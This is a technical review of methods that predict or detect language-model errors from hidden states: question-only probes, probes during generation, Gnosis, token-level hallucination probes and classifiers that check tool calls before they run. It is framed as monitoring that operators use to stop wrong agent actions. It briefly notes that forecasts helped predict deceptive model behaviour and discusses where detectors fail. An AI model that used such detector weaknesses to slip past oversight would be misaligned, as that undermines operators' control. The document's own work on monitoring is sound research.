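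He also has a commercial interest in the result. He founded SnailSafe.ai, which sells assessments based on this method, has filed a provisional US patent application, and has proposed to the US standards agency NIST that pre-deployment testing of AI systems include governability. Both papers disclose the company and the patent application. This interest makes independent confirmation more valuable, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

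No other group appears to have replicated the finding as of October 2026. Ruddell's own repetition on two machines suggests that the result doesn't depend on the hardware, but it is less independent than it looks. After a mismatched software library disturbed the Phi-3-mini readings, he accepted a new setup only if it reproduced the known Phi-3-mini values, so the experiment partly required the machines to agree.

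Anyone else who wants to try the detector has to ask him for the code. Without it, they would have to guess from the papers how he took the differences, set the baseline and found the settling point. The rest is easy to get, since Phi-3-mini is free to download and runs on a laptop.

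## Predicting a wrong answer before the first word

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate, before answering a question, the chance that they would get it right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates reached an AUROC of 0.86.

This is the earliest possible warning, and it doesn't require provoking a mistake or finding the point at which the model settles on an answer. Later work shows that a simple probe on an unmodified open model can make similar predictions. But a probe that reads only the question makes the same prediction on every run, so it can't tell which runs will produce a correct answer and which will produce an error, such as a wrong tool call.

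### A direction between two averages

Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model for the task. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the model alone and built about the simplest probe there is. They asked a model thousands of TriviaQA questions at temperature 0, stored the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and marked each answer as right or wrong. They then averaged the hidden states for the questions the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference:

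w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

The score of a new question with hidden state h is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint m of the two averages:

score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 4) for right answers and (0, 0) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (1.5, 2). A question with hidden state (3, 2) scores (1.5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 0.9, which is on the side of the right answers. One with hidden state (0, 1) scores −1.7, on the side of the wrong ones. Because the method needs only two averages, 160 questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540.

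The experiment covered six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each, predictions from early layers were poor, and the scores levelled off around the middle of the network. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe only on trivia, then tested it on which country a city is in, notable people's birth years, Olympic gold medals, plain arithmetic, and GSM8K, a collection of multi-step school word problems.

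They compared the probe with two other predictors. The first was the model's own confidence, which it stated as a percentage when asked. The second was a classifier trained to predict which questions the model would fail, using only a numerical summary of each question's text from a separate OpenAI model. If this classifier did as well as the probe, the hidden states would add no predictive information beyond the question's wording. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

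| Test questions | Probe | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, which it was trained on, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A more flexible text classifier built from decision trees beat the probe for all six, with scores of 0.83 to 0.90. So on a familiar kind of question, the wording predicted failure better than this probe did. On the four unfamiliar subjects other than GSM8K, the probe beat both rivals in 22 of 24 comparisons. One exception was arithmetic with the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence scored 0.91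 against the probe's 0.84. The hidden states therefore contain information about the model's own knowledge that carries over to new subjects, and the text classifier had no equivalent.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, and the probe scored them lowest, below the wrong answers that the model had actually attempted. The direction therefore seems to track confidence. The AUROC may also slightly overstate the probe's usefulness, since "I don't know" replies are the easiest errors to notice and do the least harm. One of Mistral-7B's highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. This probe would not warn an agent that gets one digit wrong on a subject it knows well.

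Some evidence suggests that probes can do better on confident mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) looked at financial questions to which a model kept giving the same answer when asked again. On one benchmark, FinQA, a probe on the hidden states before the answer beat the best single signal from the output by 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC across three model families. The probe did almost as well on these repeated answers as on all answers. Orgad and colleagues had found confident mistakes hard to recognise from hidden states, but their probes sorted errors by type, so the two results don't conflict. The FinQA probe could have succeeded by learning which kinds of financial question the model confidently gets wrong.

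### Easy sums and word problems

On GSM8K, the trivia probe and both competing methods performed close to chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions in the hidden states. But "arithmetic" seems the wrong word, because the same probe scored 0.78 to 0.86 on plain calculations and failed on GSM8K's multi-step problems. The plain calculations may be easy to rank by difficulty, since 531 × 955 is clearly harder than 5 + 2.

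The prompts made these problems unusually hard because their examples gave only the final number. The models got between 11% and 44% of the answers right. The experiment therefore tested immediate answers to problems that a model would normally work through in writing.

The hidden states do hold some information about whether the model will solve a GSM8K problem, but training on trivia questions doesn't find the right direction. A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified about two-thirds of the outcomes correctly, compared with half for the trivia direction. (The test set presumably held equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because otherwise always guessing "wrong" would have beaten the trivia direction on every model.)

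Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and let the models write out their working. The probes scored about 0.85 for several models on MATH, a collection of competition problems. These probes were also linear, but the researchers fitted the weights to labelled successes and failures, and picked the best layer and position among the last few tokens of the prompt.

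### Hard for students and hard for the model

A probe that predicts failure may only have learned which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry about their own method and tested it with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different training data. They compared the models' estimates on 1,476 trivia questions that only one of the two got right. On the questions only A got right, A's average estimate of its own success was 46% and B's was 41%. On those only B got right, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. So each model's estimates did reflect its own knowledge, but they were only about six percentage points higher on the questions it got right.

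Lugoloobi and colleagues could separate the two kinds of difficulty more directly, because they used about 4,000 American school mathematics competition problems rated for difficulty from students' results. They also measured each model's success rate by sampling 50 answers per problem from the smaller models and 5 from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. They trained one probe to predict difficulty for students and another to predict the model's success rate.

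The scores below are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Predictor and target | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, students' difficulty | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Probe, model's success rate | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Word frequencies, model's success rate | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
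| Prompt length, model's success rate | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

A model's hidden states are better for predicting which questions students find hard than which ones the model will get wrong. But the two differ, and a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than student difficulty ratings did at every level of reasoning effort.

The last row is a baseline whose only input is the number of words in the prompt. Longer problems tend to be harder, and hidden states reflect length, so a probe can score above chance by picking up length alone. The probe clearly beat the baseline in this table, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with greedy decoding, the baseline scored an AUROC of 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's first attempt at a program will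 pass its tests. To control for length, it fits a straight line from prompt length to each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state and gives the probe only what the line doesn't explain. This removes any linear effect of length, but not a curved one.

### More reasoning, weaker prediction

As GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer, the correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the model's own success rate falls from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar fall when they predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.78 at low effort, 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states reached 0.76 at high effort. They infer that the signal is still present when the model reasons for longer, but that a linear probe can no longer read it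 well.

The separate scores at high effort give a different picture.

| Problems | Number in test | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe did better on both large sets. The network's advantage comes entirely from AIME, a competition for strong school students, with 30 problems in the test. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC is based on only 56 pairs of one failure and one success. The linear probe ranked 21 of these correctly, and changing its score for one of the two failures could change its AUROC by up to 0.5. Without AIME, the averages are 0.77 for the linear probe and 0.72 for the network. When the target was the success rate, the network's correlation at high effort was only 0.11. So there is very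 little evidence that a non-linear probe recovers what the linear one loses.

There is better evidence for the weakening itself. On the test's 2,975 competition problems with student ratings, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.74 and then 0.69 as reasoning effort rose. On MATH it stayed at about 0.85, so longer reasoning doesn't always weaken the signal.

Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute the weakening to how GPT-OSS-20B uses extra reasoning. At higher effort, it writes more on problems that students find hard, including many that it solves reliably. Its chance of failure is therefore less and less related to difficulty for humans, which the hidden states show most clearly. That seems plausible, but there may also be simpler causes. The probe reads a hidden state from before the reasoning starts, and a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more opportunities to make or correct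 mistakes. High effort also leaves fewer failures to predict. With five samples per problem, a success rate can take only six values, and if most problems share the highest one, there are few differences left to rank.

### Forecasting the answer's hidden states

One can predict what a model's hidden states will look like while it writes an answer, rather than whether the answer will be right. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) sampled four answers from Qwen3.5-9B to each of 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each answer, they averaged the hidden states at one layer over all its tokens, which gave a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained predictors, which they call metamodels, to predict the mean of each prompt's four lists from the hidden states of the prompt alone.

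R² is the share of the variation between prompts that the forecast accounts for. Always predicting the overall average would score 0, and a perfect forecast would score 1. On new prompts from the same collection, a linear predictor reached an R² of 0.78 and a small neural network reached 0.87. Without further training, the network scored 0.73 on prompts chosen because they produce odd behaviour, and 0.68 on prompts with strict formatting instructions.

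Another version forecasts how much the answers to a prompt will differ. Its ranking of prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with the observed spread, but it overestimated the spread by about half. It gives an uncertainty signal before the first token, whereas measuring the spread directly requires sampling several answers. Like entropy, though, the spread increases with differences in wording and doesn't reflect an error that recurs in every sample.

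He and Jiralerspong found that the network's forecast helped to predict unwanted behaviour, such as deception, in all four groups they tried, though sometimes only slightly. They did not test whether the forecasts predict correctness.

These forecasts probably would not catch the wrong database name. In a hundred-token answer, writing "production" instead of "test" may change very few of the averaged hidden states, so the right and wrong calls could look almost the same. Much of what the metamodels forecast also seems to come from the prompt rather than from anything specific to the answering model. With 100,000 training prompts, they forecast Qwen3.5-9B's answers with an R² of 0.86 from its own hidden states and 0.81 from those of Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model.

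### One score for ten runs

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) defines what a probe on the question should estimate. It is the total probability of all the wrong answers the model might give:

risk(x) = Σ P(a | x), summed over the wrong answers a to prompt x

Suppose an agent is asked ten times, with sampling on, to delete old test records. It names the test database in seven runs and the production database in three, so the risk is 0.3. The hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same in all ten runs because the software has not yet sampled a token. Any probe that reads only those hidden states must therefore give every run the same score, and a perfect probe gives 0.3. A threshold below 0.3 stops all ten runs, including the seven correct ones, while a threshold above 0.3 lets the three production deletions go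 ahead. Because tied scores count half, the AUROC within these ten runs is 0.5.

The same probe looks much better when the test includes other requests. Suppose we add ten runs of an easy request that the agent always gets right, and the probe gives each a risk of 0. The 3 wrong runs and 17 right ones now make 51 pairs. The wrong run has the higher score in 30 of them, and the other 21 are ties, so the AUROC is (30 + 10.5) / 51 = 0.79. That is as good as most of the trivia results above, but the probe still can't tell a bad deletion from a good one. It scores above chance only because it separates the harder request from the easier one. To detect errors, it would have to score the three wrong runs above the seven right runs of the same request.

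With greedy decoding, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, the prompt determines the answer, but the probe still has to predict the result of computation the model hasn't done yet. For a one-word trivia answer, little of that computation remains, because the model computes the first word from the last hidden state of the prompt. But if an agent first writes a page of reasoning and, halfway down, takes the database name from the wrong row of a table, the hidden states of the prompt may contain no usable trace of that mistake.

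An accurate risk estimate may depend little on what the model knows. If a model is weak in history, a probe can score well by flagging every history question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, estimated how much of a detector's score comes from features of the question, such as its topic, and concluded that existing methods rely on them heavily. This isn't a problem for an operator while the requests stay similar, but the estimates may become unreliable when the agent gets a new kind of work.

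Some decisions require only an estimate of how likely the model is to answer a question wrongly. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of five model configurations should answer each problem. On MATH, this matched the most expensive configuration's 92% accuracy at about 30% of its cost. If a request is likely to fail, an operator could likewise pass it to a stronger model or a person before the agent starts.

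An agent also reads new text after each tool call, so a probe can make a new estimate before the next call. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cuts off recorded agent runs after the first, third, fifth or tenth turn and trains probes on the hidden state of the last token written so far. It measures AUROC within each task, comparing only runs that began with the same request. The model's choices can differ between these runs after even one turn, so a probe may then score above 0.5.

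## Reading correctness while the answer is being written

Once a model has written a few words, two runs of the same request no longer share the same hidden states. A probe that reads these states during generation can therefore, in principle, distinguish a run that will name the production database from one that will name the test database. Several detectors of this kind do clearly better than entropy. However, most of their published scores come from finished answers, and there is much less evidence that they can detect errors before the answer is written.

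### Where the signal peaks

In 2024 Orgad and colleagues showed that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. They let models answer freely in whole sentences and trained separate probes for different layers and positions. They focused on the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that determine whether the answer is right or wrong. If a sentence names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then praises the city, these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC for two instruction-tuned models.

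| Token that the probe reads | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama3-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| End of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| End of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer. The early strength is consistent with results from probes that use only the question. The peak adds information about the particular answer, but only after the model has written it.

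To use the peak, a monitor has to find the answer tokens. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that this is impractical in live use because it requires the true answer and often a second model, so it reads the end of the first sentence instead. Tool calls mostly avoid this problem because their format shows where each argument begins and ends.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found a similar peak with a different measure. They aligned 500 full-sentence responses from Qwen3.5-9B at the token where the answer begins and computed, at each step, the probability that the next token would start the correct answer. This probability predicted errors best at the answer token and did no better than chance two or more tokens earlier. Computing it requires knowing the correct answer, so it can be used in research but not as a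 detector. It also covers only the next token. When the next word is "is" or "the", the probability of a correct answer such as "Hartford" will be close to zero whatever the hidden states contain, so the chance result doesn't rule out an earlier signal in them.

In the same experiment, entropy was higher on average in wrong answers, but its values for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Entropy was also a poor way to locate the answer token, which was the highest-entropy step in only 20% of the responses.

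### Five million extra parameters

A probe on one token leaves out the rest of the response. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a detector called Gnosis that uses the prompt and the whole response. Its inputs are the final layer's hidden state for every token and the attention maps from the model's attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. An attention map is a table of how much weight one head gives to each earlier token when it processes each later one.

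For a sequence of 12,000 tokens, a single map has 144 million entries. Gnosis therefore first condenses the hidden states to 192 positions along the sequence and shrinks each map to a grid of 256 by 256, so the computation in later steps doesn't grow with the length of the response.

Two small networks then summarise the compressed data. The first looks for patterns among neighbouring positions in the hidden states, then combines all 192 positions into a short list of numbers, z₁. The second describes each attention map, for example by how widely the weight spreads and how much of it stays close to the current token. It combines these descriptions across heads and layers into another list, z₂. A last small network, f, turns both lists into the estimated probability that the answer is correct:

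p = σ(f(z₁, z₂))

Here σ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters and keeps the model's own parameters frozen, so it can't change what the model writes.

To train the detector, Ghasemabadi and Niu had each model answer about 14,000 competition-style math problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. A program checked the answers against known solutions. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model they tried, generating the data and training the detector took about 12 hours and cost $25 in rented computing.

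They tested it on three groups of questions: recent mathematics competitions, new TriviaQA questions, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects and was not used in the training. The table shows the AUROC for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The single-token probe reads only the hidden state of the final answer token. Skywork is an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a separate language model trained to grade answers.

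| Detector | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Single-token probe | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Entropy | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Skywork | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Gnosis beats the single-token probe by 9 to 16 points, and entropy also beats that probe on MMLU-Pro. Gnosis does not always beat an outside judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the question and the answer, scored 0.90 on the small model's TriviaQA answers, slightly above Gnosis. This is unsurprising, since Gemini probably stores far more trivia than a model with 1.7 billion parameters. On answers from GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini scored 0.92 to Gnosis's 0.85 in mathematics and 0.78 to 0.75 on MMLU-Pro. Ghasemabadi and Niu's own results for the largest model contradict their claim that Gnosis consistently outperforms large judges.

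All these scores use the complete response, so they measure detection after the model has written its answer. An agent's operator could still act on such a score if the software waits for it before running a tool call. Gnosis needs about 25 milliseconds, while Skywork took almost a second with a limit of 12,000 tokens.

What Gnosis has learned to recognise is less clear. In mathematics, hidden states alone and attention maps alone each scored 0.92. On trivia, adding attention maps to hidden states did not improve the score. Gnosis also processes the question, which may account for some of its score. Response length may contribute too, because wrong solutions tend to be longer and a long response leaves a different pattern when Gnosis resizes it to a fixed grid. The comparison does not include a method that uses response length alone. The test also excludes responses without a valid answer,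 which made up 36% of responses for mathematics with Qwen3-8B.

The experiments on related models suggest that much of the signal is in the text itself. A Gnosis detector built for Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.93 on mathematics answers from a related 4-billion-parameter model, against 0.96 for a detector built for that larger model. The two models have hidden states of different sizes, so the detector presumably used the hidden states that the smaller model produced when it read the larger model's answers. If so, an operator could get most of the benefit without access to the agent model's internals by running its output through a small open model. Ghasemabadi and Niu caution that a detector transfers best between models that write in a similar style.

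The compression could be a drawback for agents. In a sequence of 12,000 tokens, each of the 192 positions covers about 62 tokens, so the word "production" would share its position with about sixty harmless tokens. Nobody has tested whether Gnosis can detect a single wrong argument in a long agent run.

### Forty per cent of the way through

Ghasemabadi and Niu also tested Gnosis on only the first part of each response. Although Gnosis was trained only on complete responses, its accuracy in mathematics and trivia was close to its best after 40% of the response. In mathematics, it already matched what Skywork and the single-token probe achieved with the whole solution. If a solution would take 10,000 tokens, an operator could stop a failing run after 4,000 and avoid generating the other 6,000.

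This shows that Gnosis works before the response ends, but the response may continue well past the answer. The paper does not record where the answer first appears in each response. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* points out that trivia answers often come in the first sentence, so the first 40% of a trivia response may well contain the answer. In mathematics, a model may reach its result early and spend the remaining tokens checking it and writing it up.

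Part of the early score could also come from the question alone. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained small networks on the hidden states of either the question or the question and answer together, which makes the comparison possible for other models. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report these AUROCs:

| Questions | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.94 |
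| Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| WebQuestions | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Between 85% and 90% of the improvement over guessing was present before the model wrote anything. A detector that scores nearly as well after reading 40% of a response as it does at the end may therefore get most of its improvement over guessing from the prompt.

Kirin (2026) addressed both problems in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It received a few facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In earlier versions of the study, Kirin cut each response at the line that announces the final answer and described the result as strictly "pre-answer". An audit then showed that 871 of 1,557 responses (56%) had stated the correct conclusion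 before that line, so the probe might just have been checking an answer that was already there.

For the new test, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of each response and dropped every response that had already stated an answer by then. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's confidence in its own tokens reached 0.515. Question difficulty could explain much of the probe's performance, because on 1,164 further questions, token confidence combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did.

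In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong response to the same question, the probe gave the right response the higher score 74% of the time. A probe that read only the question would get 50%, the same as guessing, so the question's difficulty can't explain this result. With so few pairs, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time, and on a second version of the model.

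There is some evidence, from one small model on artificial logic questions, that a run that will go wrong can look different before the model states an answer. The difference is at least partly visible in the writing, because a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe. The probe helped to decide which answers to discard, but every attempt to use it to make the model produce better answers failed.

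*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes a stronger claim with weaker evidence. It infers that the model "knows" from the first reasoning step whether it will succeed, because a probe on that step predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.787, which was 98% of the score from the full reasoning. But a probe that had only detected the question's difficulty would also do nearly as well at the first step as at the last.

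Its comparison of two models is more informative. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the probe's scores for right and wrong runs was largest at the first step, at 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the model reasoned. A question doesn't get harder while the model works on it, so the growth must come from something in the run, perhaps an error building up or the answer appearing in the text.

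### What the question adds and what the answer gives away

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that a probe at the answer tokens relies on a comparison of the answer with the question in some cases and on the answer alone in others. They studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions.

Luo and colleagues' main tool is attention knockout. Suppose a model answers "Columbia" when asked for the capital of South Carolina. The researchers set to zero the attention that later tokens give to the key words, "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one the probe reads, so that the answer's hidden states contain nothing that came directly from those words. If the probe's verdict changed, they classed the case as question-anchored. If it stayed the same, they classed it as answer-anchored. Blocking randomly chosen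 words of the question made hardly any difference.

This definition guarantees some difference between the groups, so the researchers added two other tests. In one, they kept correct answers but replaced the key words in each question with those from another question. The probe's predictions changed much more often in the question-anchored cases. In the other, they removed the question and ran only the answer through the model. Predictions for the answer-anchored cases barely changed. The three interventions are not fully independent, because all of them remove or change the question. Still, it is striking that a probe can often predict whether an answer is correct when the model is not given the question.

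Question-anchored cases tended to involve well-known subjects, while answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure ones. The model answered more of the question-anchored cases correctly. One plausible explanation is that when the model has learned the fact, its hidden states reflect whether the answer fits the question, and when it hasn't, the probe has to rely on features typical of made-up answers. If so, evidence against a particular made-up answer can't appear until the model produces that answer. Before then, a probe can at most detect that the subject is unfamiliar to the model.

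This is discouraging for an agent that has to guess between `db-4` and `db-7`, because neither name looks more made-up. That is an inference, since the experiments covered only general knowledge.

A case's group can be predicted from the hidden states with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues used that prediction to strengthen or weaken the attention from the answer to the question before applying the probe. For Llama3-8B, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.83 on TriviaQA and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions. The adjustment applies only during detection and does not change the text the model generates.

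### Invented names, one token at a time

A long answer can contain dozens of correct statements and one invented citation, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which part is wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore scored every token. They asked models for detailed answers about people, scientific topics and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not.

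With these labels, they trained a linear probe that reads each token's hidden state in a layer near the end of the network and estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented item. The score for a whole name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. If a model invents the phrase "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. For a second version of the detector, they also fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which improves detection but can alter the model's output unless the training penalises such changes.

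For Llama-3.3-70B on long answers, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and the LoRA version 0.90. Entropy and semantic entropy both had 0.71, although semantic entropy takes much more computation because it samples several answers and measures how far they differ in meaning. The probes' advantage was less reliable on short trivia answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy beat the linear probe by 0.94 to 0.92 but did not beat the LoRA version.

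The LoRA version caught 72% of the 70-billion-parameter model's invented items at a false alarm rate of 10%. In an answer with 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented, the detector would flag about 14 of the invented ones and 8 of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for high-stakes use.

Labelling errors limit how precisely anyone can measure these detectors. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. A detector's score could therefore fall when the detector is right and the label is wrong, or rise when it makes the same mistakes as the labelling method.

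The probe can warn earlier than a score for the finished response because it runs alongside the model and can flag a name as soon as the model has written it, or even partway through. That is too late to prevent the name but early enough to stop everything that follows from it. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by halting the model whenever a token's score crossed a threshold and replacing the answer with "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, the model was more accurate on the questions it still answered, but when the threshold was strict enough to reduce errors meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too.

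Methods differ in which tokens of an invented name they can flag. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites work by Snel and Oh on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. In that work, entropy detected the first token of an invented passage with an AUROC near 0.8 but did little better than chance on the tokens after it. Presumably, once a model has written the first half of an invented name, it gives the second half a high probability. A monitor that relies on entropy therefore has to react to the first token, while a trained probe can also react to a later one.

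This also affects how to score a detector. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) computes precision and recall per token. If an invented name has four tokens and the detector flags one, its recall for that name is 25%, even though a person who saw the flag would check the whole name. Obeso and colleagues would count the name as caught, so scores from the two approaches are not comparable.

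Many mistakes involve no invented item. A sentence can link two real people who never met, and Obeso and colleagues say that their method may miss such errors. They also did not train it to notice text that contradicts a supplied document. The wrong database in the delete call is closer to these cases, since the production database exists. Encouragingly, the probes may have learned something broader, because the 70-billion-parameter model's linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 for wrong solutions to MATH problems without any training on mathematics. As with Gnosis, other models seem able to pick up part of the signal, since detectors built for one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when they judged another model's text.

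### What remains of the null result

The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on labelled examples can detect invented names. This contradicts Ruddell's claim that no internal measure can detect made-up facts, which he based on one untrained formula. It also undermines his explanation, because the probe relies on an internal difference between invented and real names.

He anticipates part of this objection, writing that Gnosis shows that signs of correctness exist, whereas he asks whether they are strong enough to appear before the model commits. The distinction is reasonable because the main Gnosis scores use the whole response and the name detectors react to names that the model is already writing. But it supports only the claim that a factual error gives no warning before the answer, which is much narrower than the claim in his abstract. Even the narrower claim needs a qualification,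 since probes on the question can predict that a factual answer is likely to be wrong. It is still unknown whether anything between the question and the answer shows that a particular run will get the fact wrong. Kirin's comparison within the same question is the right kind of test, but it used logic puzzles, where the model has to work out the answer rather than recall it.

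## Checking a tool call before it runs

After a model writes a tool call, the surrounding software can still keep it from running. A detector at this point can check the whole call, including any wrong word, before the call changes anything outside the model. Several groups have built detectors that do better than chance, but some of their headline scores are misleading. An alternative is to ask the model again and see whether it writes the same call, but this misses mistakes the model makes every time.

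### A reference call as the answer key

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small classifier at Amazon to score each tool call after the model writes it and before it runs. They define five kinds of error. An agent told to delete old test records could call a function that doesn't exist, choose a real function that doesn't suit the request, give an argument an invalid value, leave out a required argument, or write that the records are gone without using the tool. The classifier gives one probability that something is wrong, without identifying the kind of error.

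The call that names the production database does not strictly fit any of the five definitions, because the function exists, suits the request and accepts "production" as a value. The labels still cover this error because they come from comparing the model's call with a reference call. Healy and colleagues took conversations from Glaive, a public dataset with a reference call for each request, removed that call and had the model write its own. They marked the model's call as wrong if the function name differed from the reference, or if the arguments still differed after a program had put them into a standard form.

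This method also counts harmless differences as errors. If the reference gives a person's height as 178 centimetres and the model writes 1.78 metres, the method labels the call wrong unless the standard form covers that conversion. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the dataset carry over to the labels and that equivalent calls are hard to recognise. The classifier may therefore learn to flag some harmless departures from the dataset as well as real errors.

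Its input comes from the model's final layer. It combines the hidden state at the first token of the function name, the average hidden state over the arguments, and the hidden state at the closing delimiter, which is the bracket that ends the call:

z = [h(name), average h(arguments), h(closing bracket)]

A network with one hidden layer of 512 units turns z into the probability. It is unclear how the method would score the fifth kind of error, in which the agent skips the tool altogether, because there is no name, argument or bracket to read.

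It is also unclear whether the main results used all three parts. For Llama-3.1-8B, z should hold three times 4,096 numbers, but the classifier that Healy and colleagues describe takes only 4,096. The choice seems to matter little, since they compared ten ways of combining hidden states on one group of Qwen-7B's calls and the AUROC stayed between 0.716 and 0.721. Scores this similar would be surprising if the signal came from one wrong argument. They are easier to explain if the classifier mostly reacts to the kind of request, though the experiment didn't test that.

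The five agents handled a narrow range of requests about arithmetic, personal finance, health measurements, carbon footprints and shopping. Nearly all of their tools calculated something, such as a loan payment or a discount, so a wrong call would usually produce a wrong number. It is an open question how well the method would work on calls that delete data or send messages.

### Accuracy against a detector that never warns

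A detector that never warns has an accuracy equal to the share of calls that are correct. Healy and colleagues report how many calls were right and wrong, so readers can easily compare a detector's accuracy with this baseline.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls scored | 2,411 | 2,411 | 2,000 |
| Wrong calls | 587 (24%) | 1,036 (43%) | 333 (17%) |
| Accuracy, never warning | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
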